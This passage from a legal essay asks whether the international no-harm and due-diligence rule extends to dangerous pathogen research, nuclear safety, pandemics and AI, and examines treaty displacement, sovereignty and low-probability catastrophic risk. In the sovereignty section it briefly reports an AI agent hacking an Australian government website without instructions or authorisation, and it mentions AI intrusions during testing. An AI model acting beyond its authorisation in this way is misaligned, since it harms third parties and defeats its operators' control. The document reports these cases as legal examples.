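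The failed protocol of 2001 is better evidence for the critics, although it dealt with a different problem. The American government argued that the proposed visits would not detect cheating and would expose defence work and commercial secrets. A government can refuse inspectors for those reasons and still accept that it must keep viruses from escaping, so the protocol's failure does little to weaken the duty of care. It does weaken the case for a broad customary right to information, though the Prevention Articles partly address the concern about secrets by letting a state withhold information vital to its national security or to the protection of industrial secrets.

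The Cartagena Protocol on Biosafety of 2000, which few people mention in this debate, comes closer to addressing the danger of an engineered pathogen. Antoniazzi includes it among the instruments that apply to products of synthetic biology. Its parties must take appropriate measures to prevent modified organisms, including viruses, from crossing borders unintentionally. If a release is likely to significantly harm biodiversity, taking human health into account, they must notify the states it may affect.

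In this field the protocol is close to a written version of the no-harm rule. China is a party, but the United States is not. Under the reasoning of the 2025 opinion, the protocol would help define reasonable care for China, and the United States could not escape a customary duty by relying on a treaty it never joined. A critic may still say that states needed the protocol because custom did not already bind them, but that is an argument about whether the custom exists, not about whether the treaty displaces it.

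### Nuclear safety

The Non-Proliferation Treaty determines who may have nuclear weapons but has no rules on how safely they must be stored. In 1996, the International Court of Justice declined to infer from states' possession of nuclear weapons that they may use them. A government that cited the treaty to excuse careless storage would be making a weaker version of the same argument. The treaty also recognises a right to peaceful nuclear energy, but that right is more relevant to sovereignty than to displacement.

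The Convention on Nuclear Safety appears to elaborate the duty of care. It reaffirms that responsibility for safety rests with the state that has jurisdiction over the plant and requires that state to set up a regulator and a licensing system. Parties review each other's reports at periodic meetings and impose no penalties. Critics can fairly say that governments chose this mild supervision deliberately, but that choice was about how to supervise the convention. A state can owe a duty under customary law without having agreed to a strict procedure for enforcing it.

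The convention is narrower than the Prevention Articles on one point. Before building a plant, a party must consult other parties "in the vicinity" if the plant is likely to affect them, while the Prevention Articles require notice to any state likely to be affected, however distant. A court might well apply the convention's more specific rule to determine whom a government must consult about where to build a civil power plant.

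States have been willing to extend some nuclear duties beyond neighbours. After Chernobyl exploded in April 1986 and its fallout crossed much of Europe, states adopted the Early Notification Convention that September. It requires notice to every state that a release may physically affect.

When nuclear negotiators considered general international law, they preserved it. The Paris Convention of 1960 and the Vienna Convention of 1963 make the operators of nuclear installations liable to victims and allow national law to cap the amount. Despite these detailed rules, the Vienna Convention provides that it does not affect a state party's rights, "if any", under the general rules of public international law on nuclear damage, and an annex to the Paris Convention has a similar clause. The negotiators agreed that the treaty should not take such rights away, though the words "if any" show that they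 did not agree on whether the rights existed.

Accidents with nuclear weapons are the critics' best example. The Early Notification Convention requires parties to report civil nuclear accidents and many military ones, but provides only that they "may" report accidents involving nuclear weapons. The five recognised nuclear powers then declared that they would report such accidents voluntarily. The parties plainly chose to leave these reports optional, which supports a serious argument that no stricter customary duty to notify applies between them. Even so, allowing states to stay silent about an accident does not permit them to store warheads carelessly.

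### Epidemics: a gap or a limit

The most important gap for the extension is in health law. Villarreal (2022), in *Pandemic Risk and International Law*, finds that under existing instruments "the origins of pandemics as such fall beyond states' obligations". The International Health Regulations organise surveillance and a rapid response once a disease has appeared, but no rule makes a state responsible for the outbreak itself. Villarreal attributes this to an old assumption that pandemics are inevitable, reinforced because scientists could say little about which activities cause them.

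He gives examples of how ordinary those activities can be. Investigators traced the 2009 H1N1 influenza to a pig farm in Mexico. The West African Ebola epidemic probably began in December 2013 when a small child played with a wild animal, which international law could hardly forbid. Before the 2009 outbreak, forecasters had expected the next influenza pandemic to start in South Asia, and none of their maps marked North America as a danger.

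If the treaties are silent because governments mistakenly thought outbreaks were unavoidable, proponents have the stronger argument. Those governments had not addressed the matter, let alone decided to keep a freedom to cause outbreaks, and under the study group's ninth conclusion, general law applies where special law makes no provision. The case is strongest for laboratory accidents, which nobody considered inevitable.

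Antoniazzi describes a similar silence in wildlife law. In March 2020 the secretariat of CITES, the treaty on trade in endangered species, declined to comment on a possible link between wild meat and the pandemic because it considered zoonotic diseases outside its remit. She thinks the refusal was hasty, since the treaty already protects several species that have carried such diseases. But the secretariat's refusal to address the problem was not a declaration that states may cause it. Antoniazzi would read the treaties so that they support each other, an approach she takes from a UN Secretary-General's report.

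Critics can reply that health diplomats have had more than a century to address the origins of outbreaks. Villarreal notes that the first international rules on epidemics, in the nineteenth century, were meant to protect Europeans from "exotic" diseases without stopping their trade. The Regulations still aim to avoid "unnecessary interference with international traffic and trade". On this reading, governments settled on a balance between health and commerce, and a new duty to prevent outbreaks would upset it.

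Article 3 of the Regulations also supports the critics. Under it, states have the sovereign right to legislate in pursuance of their health policies, and in doing so they should uphold the purpose of the Regulations. This closely follows the first half of Principle 21, on the right to exploit natural resources, but there is no equivalent of the second half, on not damaging other states. The Biodiversity Convention of 1992 includes both halves. Treaty lawyers would have known the complete formula by 2005, so the omission was probably deliberate.

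Even so, the omission does not meet the test for displacement. A state can have both a right to legislate and a duty to legislate carefully, and the clause itself makes the right subject to "the principles of international law". A conflict would arise only over containment. If custom required a government to stop all departing travellers at the first sign of a new disease, the Regulations might forbid that as unnecessary. The Regulations should then prevail between their parties. That would limit the part of the extension that Capicchiano Young finds most dangerous, but not its application to laboratory safety.

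A duty to warn other states causes less difficulty, because a government that notifies the WHO under the International Health Regulations is free to tell its neighbours as well.

The 2024 amendments to the International Health Regulations do not regulate how pandemics start. They define a "pandemic emergency", which fills a gap Villarreal had criticized, and say more about solidarity and finance. They took effect in September 2025 for most parties, but not for the United States, which had rejected them. Governments were negotiating a separate agreement on prevention at the same time and had an obvious reason to address the origins of pandemics there, though critics might call the omission from the amendments a second refusal.

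Villarreal treats the no-harm rule as a model for obligations that states might create, such as duties to control the activities that most increase the risk of a pandemic. He does not claim that custom already fills the gap. Under his proposal, responsibility would depend on whether a state had taken sufficient steps to reduce the risk, whether or not an outbreak followed. This standard is very close to due diligence, but he presents it as *lex ferenda*. His article is good evidence that the treaties are silent, but it provides no evidence of a customary duty. Huang's argument from practice under the Regulations does not help much to establish a duty to reduce risk in advance, since a custom that grew out of reactive rules would probably be reactive too.

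### The Pandemic Agreement

The World Health Assembly adopted the Pandemic Agreement in May 2025, but it is not yet in force. States can sign it only after the Assembly adopts an annex on sharing pathogen samples and the benefits that come from them, and sixty states must ratify it before it takes effect. Until then, the agreement binds no state and so cannot displace customary international law.

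The WHO Pandemic Agreement is still the best evidence of what governments think about the origins of pandemics, because its negotiators could no longer regard pandemics as inevitable. It provides for national prevention plans that cover infections passing from animals to people and the accidental release of pathogens from laboratories. These duties are heavily qualified by each country's capacity and resources. Villarreal's description of the law as purely reactive will be out of date once the duties take effect.

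The drafting history of the pandemic agreement is awkward for proponents of extending the no-harm rule. The negotiators' draft of February 2023 recognised states' sovereign right to manage public health, provided that activities within their jurisdiction or control did not damage other states and their peoples. This condition adapted the no-harm rule in Principle 21 to pandemics. The adopted text keeps a sovereign right to legislate but drops the condition.

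Some governments may have wanted the deletion because they feared claims for compensation after COVID-19. Others may have thought the condition unnecessary, or out of place in a list of guiding principles. The 2025 opinion requires a discernible intention to exclude a customary duty, and none of these explanations amounts to one, so the deletion does not establish displacement.

The omission is much more damaging as evidence about custom. Proponents need to show that states believe the no-harm rule already covers epidemics. States considered a sentence that would have confirmed this, in the treaty best suited to it, and left it out. A single omission does not disprove *opinio juris*, particularly if the reasons were mixed. But the objection is most persuasive when critics use the treaties to show what governments were unwilling to accept, rather than to argue that the treaties displace the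 no-harm rule.

If the agreement enters into force, it could also help proponents by giving a court that already accepted a customary duty provisions on laboratory safety and animal infections to use in deciding what reasonable care involves. The climate opinion suggests that a government that carried out those provisions in good faith would have largely met its customary duty.

### The convention on AI

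There is very little special law on AI that could displace the general law of transboundary harm. The Council of Europe's convention on AI mostly protects individuals. It does not regulate what one state owes another if an AI system causes a disaster abroad, and a state could comply with it fully while also taking care to prevent such a disaster.

The convention deliberately excludes national defence, and parties need not apply it to activities that protect their national security. It also exempts research and development on systems not yet in use, unless testing could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. These exclusions cover much of the work that worries people most, including military systems and powerful models that a company has not released. The intrusions that Meta, Anthropic and OpenAI disclosed in 2026 happened during testing, so it is debatable whether the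 convention would have applied to them.

The convention's exemption for national security would only partly support a critic who said that governments looked at the most dangerous uses of AI and chose to leave themselves free of international duties. The negotiators wrote the exemption on the assumption that exempt activities would still be conducted consistently with applicable international law. They would not have done so if they had wanted no such duties to apply. They kept these activities out of this convention and left other law as it was.

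The convention also has a limited membership. China took no part in it, and a treaty can displace custom only between the states that have accepted it. If a general duty to prevent catastrophic harm covers AI, the convention will not displace it. The critics' stronger argument about AI is that the governments drafting the first AI treaty referred to "applicable international law" without indicating that it included such a duty.

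## Sovereignty and scientific freedom

Even if the duty of prevention covers laboratories and AI companies, and no treaty displaces it, critics object to the freedom it would take away. The extension would give foreign governments a say in a laboratory that stands on the state's own soil, even though its staff work under that state's law and most of what they do harms nobody. Some critics defend the state's freedom to regulate as it chooses, and others defend the scientist's freedom to do research. These two defences can conflict, because a government that invokes sovereignty usually wants to keep its own power over its scientists.

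### The affected state's sovereignty

In the *Lotus* case of 1927, about a collision between a French and a Turkish ship, the Permanent Court of International Justice said that restrictions on the independence of states cannot be presumed. Critics can cite that principle, but in 1923 the same court had held that whether a matter belongs to one state alone depends on how international law has developed. Once a state owes others an obligation on a subject, the subject is no longer purely domestic. A government therefore cannot refute a duty of care by calling laboratory regulation an internal affair, because that description assumes there is no duty. Critics can still use *Lotus* to demand solid proof of the duty, but that returns them to the argument about state practice.

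The state that suffers the harm has sovereignty too. Foster (2024), in *Due Regard for Future Generations*, treats the no-harm rule as a corollary of sovereignty. She cites the 1928 *Island of Palmas* arbitration between the United States and the Netherlands, in which the arbitrator Max Huber held that a state's authority over its territory brings a duty to protect other states' rights there. If a virus from a foreign laboratory kills people in a neighbouring country, that country's government has lost some control over what happens in its territory.

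Both states can also invoke sovereignty when the technology is AI. Tsvetelina van Benthem's *Two nodes of interaction* (EJIL: Talk!, 2026) recounts a report from late September that an OpenAI agent had hacked an Australian government website without instructions or authorisation. The United States could invoke its sovereignty to regulate OpenAI as it sees fit, but Australia could also invoke its own to protect its government's computers. Van Benthem asks whether a state that uses AI can violate another's sovereignty without intending to. Here a company ran the agent, so Australia would also have to show that the United States was responsible for the company's conduct or owed a duty of care over it. Australia's sovereignty gives it an interest worth protecting but does not by itself prove that duty.

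Governments argued about this balance while the International Law Commission was drafting its articles. Five of them commented on the 1998 draft in the United Nations' *International liability for injurious consequences* (2000). France wanted the text to recognise that a state's freedom to act on its territory is not unlimited. Turkey, which had voted against the 1997 UN convention on international rivers, complained that the draft left out states' sovereignty over their natural resources. The Commission put both points into the preamble of the 2001 articles. Turkey's point gives critics of the extension little support, since neither a virus nor an AI model is a natural resource. France's point leaves the limit on a state's freedom undefined.

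### How Articles 9 and 10 balance the interests

In consultations under Article 9, the states concerned first agree on a time frame and then look for "an equitable balance of interests". Article 10 lists what they have to consider:

- the degree of risk, and the means of preventing or repairing the harm;
- the importance of the activity to the state of origin, against the potential harm to the affected state;
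- the risk to the environment, and the means of protecting or restoring it;
- how far each side will contribute to the cost of prevention;
- whether the activity can bear that cost, and whether the operator could carry it out elsewhere, by other means, or replace it;
- the standards that the affected state applies to comparable activities, and those that other countries apply.

In its commentary, the International Law Commission (2001) gave these factors no order or weight and left the list open. It drew on a 1927 German case about the Danube's waters, in which the court considered both the injury itself and how it compared with the advantage to the other side. The last factor makes it hard for a government that permits risky virus research at home to demand that a neighbour ban it, although the commentary does not treat a state's own standards as conclusive.

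The rule against a veto comes largely from the *Lake Lanoux* arbitration of 1957, in which Spain objected to a French plan to divert water from a lake in the Pyrenees. The tribunal required genuine consultations, but noted that an affected state might paralyse them in bad faith. The Commission concluded that the state of origin must be able to go ahead if talks fail, or its neighbours would have a veto in practice. Pemmaraju reads *Pulp Mills* the same way, as holding that the duty to negotiate gave Argentina no veto and that Uruguay could proceed at its own risk. Turkey objected in 2000 to any system of prior consent, but the articles do not contain one.

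A government's freedom to act may be limited even after the talks fail. Foster draws on the International Court of Justice's remarks about the reasonable exercise of sovereignty to suggest that a state must at least avoid "manifestly excessive adverse impacts" on others. She is writing about future generations and the climate. If the test also applied to living neighbours, a government would have wide discretion over ordinary industry but much less over an experiment that offered little benefit and could cause a pandemic.

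The consultation procedure works better among neighbours than worldwide. The Commission expected most activities to concern a few states, and suggested sharing information through international organisations when it might affect many. A pathogen that could cause a pandemic concerns nearly two hundred states. Any of them could ask for consultations, and a rival could ask for an AI project to be suspended mainly to slow it down. Article 11 prevents some abuse by requiring the complaining state to document its reasons and show more than "a vague and unsubstantiated apprehension". Article 14 lets the host state withhold vital secrets if it gives as much information as it can, such as a general description of the risk. These safeguards would not stop a rival with a well-documented case. The sovereignty objection therefore has force here, and a government could reasonably accept the duty of care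 while refusing to consult every state about it.

### Licensing, inspection and monitoring

The duty binds governments, and they apply it to private people through domestic law. Article 6 requires a licence for hazardous activities and for any major change to them, and the state must, if necessary, withdraw the licence of an operator who breaks its terms. Article 5 requires "suitable monitoring mechanisms", by which the Commission meant the inspections that states generally carry out on hazardous activities. The state decides the form of the licence, who assesses the risk, what the assessment contains, and whether an existing plant must close while its operator applies.

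States already use such powers over reactors and dangerous laboratories, and some are beginning to use them over computing. Britain designated data centres as critical national infrastructure in 2024, and van Benthem notes that such designations oblige operators to reduce risks and report them. Britain is protecting itself, so this isn't evidence that it believes it owes a duty to others. But a government that inspects data centres for its own security can hardly argue that inspection itself infringes its sovereignty, so its objection must be to answering for the results abroad.

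Article 13 goes further into domestic politics by requiring a state to inform the public likely to suffer from an activity, including people in other countries, and find out their views. This could mean hearings in a few towns for a smelter, but the public for a laboratory working on pandemic viruses is everyone, and there is little sign that customary law requires anything of the kind. Defence research is a separate problem because the articles protect secrets but do not expressly exempt military activities, which the Netherlands told the Commission in 2000 it assumed fell outside the draft.

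The most intrusive proposal is a duty to monitor computer networks and infrastructure, which Okwori (2026), in *The Obligation Within the Obligation*, argues is the most important step in preventing cyber harm. The reason is the knowledge requirement in *Corfu Channel*. Attacks are hard to trace, and as Völkerrechtsblog's *Rethinking the Territorial Tort Exception in the Age of Proxy States* points out, a victim who has to prove what the government knew may have no remedy. ORF's *The Responsibility to Inspect* identifies a perverse incentive not to monitor, since a state that monitors more is more likely to be liable for an attack it failed to stop. A duty to monitor would remove the advantage a government gets from not looking.

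The objection is that monitoring every network means watching everyone who uses one. A government would have to weaken encryption to read encrypted messages, and governments that already censor the internet could cite an international duty as justification. Okwori mentions privacy and state capacity but sets both aside as out of scope. The case for the duty remains incomplete without them, because they determine how far it can go.

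Proponents have a good legal answer. In 2007, in Bosnia's case against Serbia over the Srebrenica genocide, the International Court of Justice held that a state must use all means reasonably available to it to prevent genocide, but only within the limits of international law. If that limit applies to the duty to prevent genocide, it also applies to a duty to prevent hacking. The International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights forbids arbitrary interference with privacy, so due diligence cannot require a government to interfere in this way. These legal limits give people little protection, though, in countries without independent courts.

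A narrower duty avoids most of the difficulty. Costa Rica, the government most favourable to the extension, rejects a general obligation to monitor and asks for reasonable vigilance. Its examples are laws against cybercrime, warnings to victim states, and an emergency response team with national contact points, none of which involves reading people's messages. The UN experts' 2021 report does not recommend general monitoring either. Governments therefore show some support for a duty of targeted vigilance but very little for one of general surveillance.

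The privacy objection hardly applies to inspecting a laboratory, because the inspection intrudes on only one institution. For AI developers, the objection's force depends on what is inspected. Checking how a company tests an unreleased model, or how well it guards the model against theft, is much like inspecting a laboratory, but checking how customers use the model after release can mean reading their conversations. Oyarzábal thinks that better technology raises the standard of what a state ought to know. If he is right, cheap automated monitoring could widen a state's duty to monitor without any government agreeing to the change, which is a reason to include the privacy limit in any statement of that duty.

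### Rights to research and to peaceful technology

Three treaty provisions come up whenever someone proposes to restrict dangerous research. They protect different people against different things.

| Provision | Who can invoke it | What it protects | Main limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Covenant on Economic, Social and Cultural Rights, Article 15(3) | Researchers, against a government bound by the covenant | "the freedom indispensable for scientific research" | Limits set by law to promote the general welfare in a democratic society |
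| Biological Weapons Convention, Article X | States that are parties | The fullest possible exchange of equipment, materials and information | Peaceful purposes; no help with making weapons |
| Non-Proliferation Treaty, Article IV | States that are parties | Research, production and use of nuclear energy, without discrimination | Peaceful purposes; the treaty's bans on spreading or acquiring weapons |

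Freedom of scientific research is a human right under the International Covenant on Economic, Social and Cultural Rights. The drafters debated whether to state a purpose for science that would exclude harmful uses, but they adopted a text without one. In General Comment 25, the UN committee that monitors the covenant says states must respect this freedom as well as develop and spread science (United Nations (2020)). The committee also expects strict justification for any limit on the content of research. But Article 4 of the covenant permits limits, and Article 12 obliges states to take steps to prevent and control epidemics. A government that licenses virus research acts under both articles. China is a party to the covenant. The United States has signed but not ratified it, so American researchers must rely mainly on their own constitution.

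Article X of the Biological Weapons Convention gives rights to states, and governments have argued about it for decades. Several developing countries say that Western export controls on biological equipment deny them the exchange that Article X promises. The exporters reply that Article III forbids them to help anyone make biological weapons. Article X also requires parties to implement the convention without hampering one another's economic or technological development. This requirement concerns how states implement the convention and does not exempt peaceful laboratories from other rules.

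Article IV of the Non-Proliferation Treaty has similar limits. It opens with "Nothing in this Treaty", so it only bars reading the treaty itself as taking away the right to peaceful nuclear energy. Other law can still regulate how states exercise that right, as the Convention on Nuclear Safety does. Iran cited Article IV to defend its uranium enrichment, but the Security Council demanded in 2006 that it stop. That demand is hard to reconcile with any claim that the right is absolute, although the Council was concerned about weapons rather than accidents and has powers under the UN Charter that a neighbouring state lacks.

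### A request to stop an experiment

In 2011 Ron Fouchier's team in Rotterdam altered an H5N1 bird flu virus so that it could spread through the air between ferrets. The team wanted to learn which mutations to watch for in nature. Suppose a university now plans a similar experiment under a government licence, and three other states ask the host government to stop it.

Under Article 11, the three states must first explain in writing why they think the experiment endangers them. They could describe the planned changes to the virus and cite past escapes from laboratories. The host must then take what the commentary calls a "second look" at its risk assessment. It may answer that its containment makes significant harm too unlikely to count, but it must give documented reasons. If the three states are not satisfied, they can insist on consultations and ask for precautions or, where appropriate,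 a suspension for a reasonable period. The case for a suspension is fairly strong, since a pause is much less of a burden on a laboratory than on a power station, but it is doubtful that customary law requires one.

The governments then weigh the factors in Article 10. Nobody can repair the harm from a pandemic, and this counts heavily against the experiment. The host may point to better vaccines and surveillance. Read literally, the second factor counts only advantages "for the State of origin", although vaccine research may benefit everyone, the complaining states included. The list of factors is open, so the host can add this wider benefit. The complaining states can ask whether the team could answer its question with a weakened strain, and the host can ask what experiments those states allow at home. If the governments still disagree, the host may let the work continue after taking the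 complaining states' interests into account.

The International Covenant on Economic, Social and Cultural Rights governs how the host state treats its scientists. To cancel the experiment, the host needs a legal basis and a reason connected with the general welfare, and pleasing foreign governments is not enough. It should also consider stricter containment or a safer strain before a ban. A credible danger of escape is a sufficient reason, and the host need not rely on the safety of foreigners, because its own residents would be among the first victims. Article 15(3) of the covenant therefore affects how the host stops the experiment and how well it must justify doing so, but does not entitle the scientists to continue regardless of the risk.

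Under the Biological Weapons Convention, the host must be able to show a peaceful justification for the types and quantities of virus it holds. The other states can ask for consultations under Article V, but they would need grounds to believe that the host had broken the convention before complaining to the Security Council. Article X gives the host a claim to share in peaceful biology, but it does not entitle the host to this particular experiment or oblige a supplier to send materials for it in every case. The Non-Proliferation Treaty does not cover viruses. If the three states were objecting to a new reactor, the treaty's Article IV would protect the host's right to nuclear power, but the host would still have to run the reactor safely.

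None of these rules forces the host state to choose between its neighbours' demands and its scientists' freedom. The conflict is sharper over publication. The Dutch government required Fouchier to get an export licence before publishing his results, reasoning that they could help someone make a weapon. The Prevention Articles cover the physical consequences of an activity itself, whereas this danger depends on someone else deciding to misuse the knowledge. A state that asked the host to suppress a paper would therefore have little support in them, and Article 15(3) of the International Covenant on Economic, Social and Cultural Rights would weigh heavily against the request. The objection from scientific freedom is weak against rules on containment but much stronger against rules on what scientists may learn or publish.

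### Developing countries and the standard of care

Developing countries also object that rules written for rich states would keep them out of new technology. Turkey argued in 2000 that countries that had already industrialised would only have to manage their existing plants with due diligence, while poorer ones would have to obtain authorisations, assess impacts, consult their neighbours and perhaps suspend their projects. Article 6 meets part of this objection by extending the licensing requirement to existing activities. But a country that built its first reactors or trained its first large AI models before such procedures existed keeps what it gained, while later entrants have to follow them from the start.

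Proponents reply that due diligence has never been a uniform standard. The Rio Declaration warned that environmental standards suitable for some countries could impose unwarranted costs on others, especially developing ones. Pemmaraju recalls that the Commission's drafters thought no single format for risk assessment was possible. James Crawford and Bruno Simma wanted the duty to be as specific and uniform as possible, while governments as different as Switzerland and Tanzania thought that what it required could be determined only in a particular context. The Commission let the standard vary with a state's means but required a minimum of vigilance and monitoring from all states. It took that minimum from Huber, who had called it a natural attribute of any government in an arbitration about Spanish Morocco.

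More recent statements also tie due diligence to a state's capacity. In the cyber debate, the Czech Republic called capacity the key problem in applying due diligence and linked it to help for weaker states, according to CCDCOE. Oyarzábal would consider each state's ability while avoiding "a complete relativization" of the duty, and wants the Commission to study how cooperation could help states that cannot comply alone.

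This reply answers the objection about uniformity, but it does not secure access to technology. A lower standard excuses a poor country from some precautions without giving it a laboratory or the money to run one. The commentary to Article 4 encourages outside states that could help to cooperate, but they have no legal obligation to do so. Article X of the Biological Weapons Convention and Article IV of the Non-Proliferation Treaty provide a better basis for claiming assistance, but no comparable treaty right exists for AI.

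### Weak controls and high hazards

A standard of care that is lower for states with less capacity may also be lowest where the danger is greatest. A poor country with a high-containment laboratory would have to take much more care because of the hazard, but would be excused from some of that care because it lacks resources. The Commission's commentary does not rank the two considerations.

How serious this is depends on the technology. It is serious in cyberspace, because the states that owe the least vigilance are those with weak infrastructure, and attackers often route their operations through them, as the Völkerrechtsblog post on proxy states observes. It is much less serious for frontier AI for now, because the companies that train the most capable models are mostly in the United States and China, which can afford the strictest supervision. Natural outbreaks are closer to the cyberspace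 case, because many of the countries where new diseases emerge cannot pay for good surveillance.

Operators can also move to states with weaker rules. The seabed chamber of the Law of the Sea Tribunal addressed this problem in a 2011 opinion, after Nauru, which wanted to sponsor a mining company, asked what a small developing state would be liable for. The chamber held that rich and poor sponsoring states generally have the same responsibilities, because otherwise companies might set up in states "of convenience" to escape strict rules. It allowed the required precautions to vary somewhat with a state's scientific knowledge and technical capability. The opinion interprets only one treaty, but an AI developer or a biotechnology firm could seek out a lenient state in the same way.

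The best answer is to distinguish what a government permits from what merely happens on its territory. Poverty can excuse a ministry that fails to detect a hidden hacker or a virus in a remote village. It is a much weaker excuse for licensing a laboratory that the ministry knows it cannot inspect, because refusing a licence takes few resources and no advanced equipment. The standard would then vary with a state's wealth for general surveillance but stay high for hazardous projects that need permission. The Commission did not draw this distinction, but it fits the articles, which require every state, rich or poor, to have an authorisation process and do a minimum of monitoring.

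It also revives the complaint about access, since a country that cannot supervise a dangerous laboratory would have to go without one. The fourth factor in Article 10 partly answers this complaint. If the states that fear an accident are willing to pay for containment and trained inspectors, the host can reasonably be expected to take more expensive precautions, according to the commentary. If they refuse, the host must still take the affordable precautions that Article 3 requires.

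## Rare and vast risks: thresholds, causation and compensation

The balancing of interests under Article 10 starts with the degree of risk, so the governments concerned need at least a rough estimate of it. Critics say nobody has one for an engineered pathogen or a powerful AI system. Courts developed the doctrine for measurable dangers, and these critics argue that its tests for risk, causation and compensation fail when a disaster is improbable, enormous and unprecedented.

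### Low probability, disastrous harm

The Prevention Articles support the proponents' position. Under Article 2(a), the risks that trigger the duty include "a low probability of causing disastrous transboundary harm" as well as a high probability of significant harm. These are the two ends of a range, and the articles cover everything between them. They exclude a very low probability of merely significant harm, because the International Law Commission did not want the duty to apply to "virtually any activity". The commentary in the Commission's *Prevention of Transboundary Harm from Hazardous Activities* (2001) makes the threshold depend on the "combined effect" of how likely an accident is and how much damage it would do. The Commission took this idea from a 1990 European code on accidental pollution of rivers and lakes.

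Two courts have since tied the standard of care to the probability and severity of harm. In 2024 the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea advised that states must use due diligence to keep greenhouse gases from polluting the sea. It called the standard "stringent" because the harm could be serious and irreversible, according to IISD's *ITLOS Clarifies State Obligations under UNCLOS in Relation to Climate Change*. The International Court of Justice followed the tribunal in 2025, holding that whether a risk exists depends on probability and severity together, and that the required care becomes more demanding as they rise.

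But climate change is both likely and severe, and the judges had decades of agreed science on it. They did not have to decide how the law treats a risk of extreme harm that is very unlikely to occur. A court facing that question needs a rule for combining severity and probability, and neither the articles nor the climate opinions provide one.

### A plant and a laboratory

The obvious rule is to multiply the chance of a disaster each year by the number of deaths it would cause. This gives the expected toll, which is the average number of deaths a year over a very long run. In a purely illustrative example, a chemical plant has a 10 per cent chance each year of an accident that would kill 100 people abroad, and a laboratory has a 1 in 100,000 chance each year of releasing a virus that would kill 10 million.

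| Activity | Yearly chance | Deaths if it happens | Expected deaths a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plant | 1 in 10 | 100 | 10 |
| Laboratory, central estimate | 1 in 100,000 | 10 million | 100 |
| Laboratory, highest estimate | 1 in 10,000 | 10 million | 1,000 |
| Laboratory, lowest estimate | 1 in 10 million | 10 million | 1 |

On the central estimate, the laboratory is ten times as dangerous as the plant, and its government should take more care. But suppose experts can say only that the true chance lies between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 10 million. The laboratory could then be anywhere from a tenth to a hundred times as dangerous as the plant. If its government has approved only ordinary containment, whether the government has broken its duty depends on which figure a court accepts.

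No court could check the estimated risk of a release from the laboratory. Even at the highest estimate, the laboratory has a 99 per cent chance of running for a century without a release, so a clean record would be consistent with every estimate in the range. An error in the plant's estimated risk, by contrast, would probably show up in the accident record within a few decades.

Real estimates are further apart. *Gain-of-Function Research*, an ethical analysis of experiments that make pathogens more dangerous, quotes a comparison by Daniel Rozell. Marc Lipsitch and Thomas Inglesby used infection records from high-containment laboratories to estimate that, in each year of operation, one laboratory has a 0.01 to 0.1 per cent chance of starting a pandemic that would kill between 2 million and 1.4 billion people. Ron Fouchier, who ran the H5N1 ferret experiments in Rotterdam, started from the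 same data but allowed for his own laboratory's special precautions, and estimated one pandemic every 33 billion years. The two probabilities differ by a factor of at least three million.

More detailed work has narrowed the range of estimates, but it is still wide. *Existential Risk and Cost-Effective Biosecurity* uses figures from the consultancy Gryphon Scientific, which put the yearly chance of a pandemic from an accident in American research of this kind at between 0.002 and 0.1 per cent, a fiftyfold difference.

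### Why experts cannot settle the figure

A court would normally ask an expert. Johnson (2017), in *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research*, explains why that may not help. The paper's example is the Large Hadron Collider, a particle accelerator near Geneva that some critics feared could create a black hole and destroy the earth. In 1999 physicists gave an assurance that no collider in the foreseeable future could make a black hole. In 2001 two teams of theorists showed that, on certain assumptions, the Large Hadron Collider could. CERN, the organisation that runs it, then argued that any such black hole would evaporate at once, but dropped the argument after a leading theorist questioned it in 2004. All five members of the group that reviewed the collider's safety from 2007 came from CERN's theory division.

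Johnson argues that the people able to check the estimate were tied to the project, and that checking it properly required physics that only the experiment could confirm, though he does not conclude that the collider was dangerous. A government faces much the same difficulty in checking an AI model when the company that trained it knows far more about it than anyone else.

Very small figures have another weakness. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, point out that an expert who calculates the chance of a disaster gives the chance on the assumption that the calculation is sound. The full probability has two parts:

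P(disaster) = P(disaster if sound) × P(sound) + P(disaster if flawed) × P(flawed)

Suppose the laboratory's assessors report a yearly chance of a release of 1 in 10 million, but there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that they have made a serious mistake in their reasoning, in which case the true yearly chance is 1 in 1,000. The possibility of a mistake then adds 1 in a million to the risk, ten times the figure they reported. The expected toll rises from 1 to about 11, slightly more than the plant's. A 1 in 1,000 chance of error is generous to the assessors. Four engineering reviews missed a design fault that caused one of the collider's magnets to explode during a test in 2007.

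This weakens the governments' position more than that of the proponents of extending the law, although critics take it as proof that the numbers are worthless. Governments are usually the ones relying on a very small probability, and if a ministry's whole defence is that it calculated a 1 in 10 million chance of harm, a court has good reason to give it little weight.

### Disasters that anyone can imagine

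The duty might instead forbid everything. Even a very improbable disaster has a large expected toll if it is big enough, so a hostile government could object to any project by imagining a worse catastrophe. Philosophers call this problem Pascal's mugging. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) defends the principle that the worse a possible disaster is, the less probable it has to be before people should act on it. The paper replies that the problem does not arise for AI, because the probabilities people claim are far from tiny. It adds that risk managers always work with imprecise and contested probabilities, since they also have to judge the option of doing nothing.

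That reply does not help a government whose experiment really does pose only a remote risk. Article 2(a) does not help it either, because the Commission excluded very low probabilities of significant harm but set no minimum probability for disastrous harm.

A requirement of evidence keeps out fanciful risks. The International Court of Justice held in 2025 that a state fails to exercise due diligence if it disregards "plausible indications of potential risks", and it treated precaution as part of the customary duty. The danger of a laboratory escape easily meets that test. *Modeling the effects of routine screening for accidental lab-acquired infections* lists SARS outbreaks linked to laboratories in Singapore and Taiwan in 2003 and in Beijing in 2004. The black hole risk arguably met the test only after the theorists' work of 2001. The word "plausible" gives judges a good deal of discretion,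 but they can hear argument about whether evidence is plausible, which they can hardly do about a chance of 1 in 10 million.

A government can also make a risk look negligible by dividing it up. *Modeling the effects of routine screening for accidental lab-acquired infections* emphasises that the risk from one facility in one year is probably low but accumulates across facilities and years. In 2017, 14 laboratories around the world were working on bird flu viruses modified to spread through the air between mammals. If each had the illustrative laboratory's annual chance of a release, 1 in 100,000, the chance of at least one release in twenty years would be about 1 in 360. The Court requires states to assess the cumulative effects of activities under their jurisdiction, so a government with several such laboratories could not dismiss the risk from each one separately.

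### Assessment and notification

The proponents' best answer is that a court can check whether anybody tried to estimate a probability, even if it cannot check the probability itself. The 2025 opinion strengthened this answer. The Court treated the duty to assess industrial projects as one instance of a more general rule that states must assess environmental risks. Jutta Brunnée infers on Völkerrechtsblog that a failure to assess could in itself breach the duty of prevention. She notes that the Court's earlier judgments had seemed to require actual harm to find a breach of the substantive duty.

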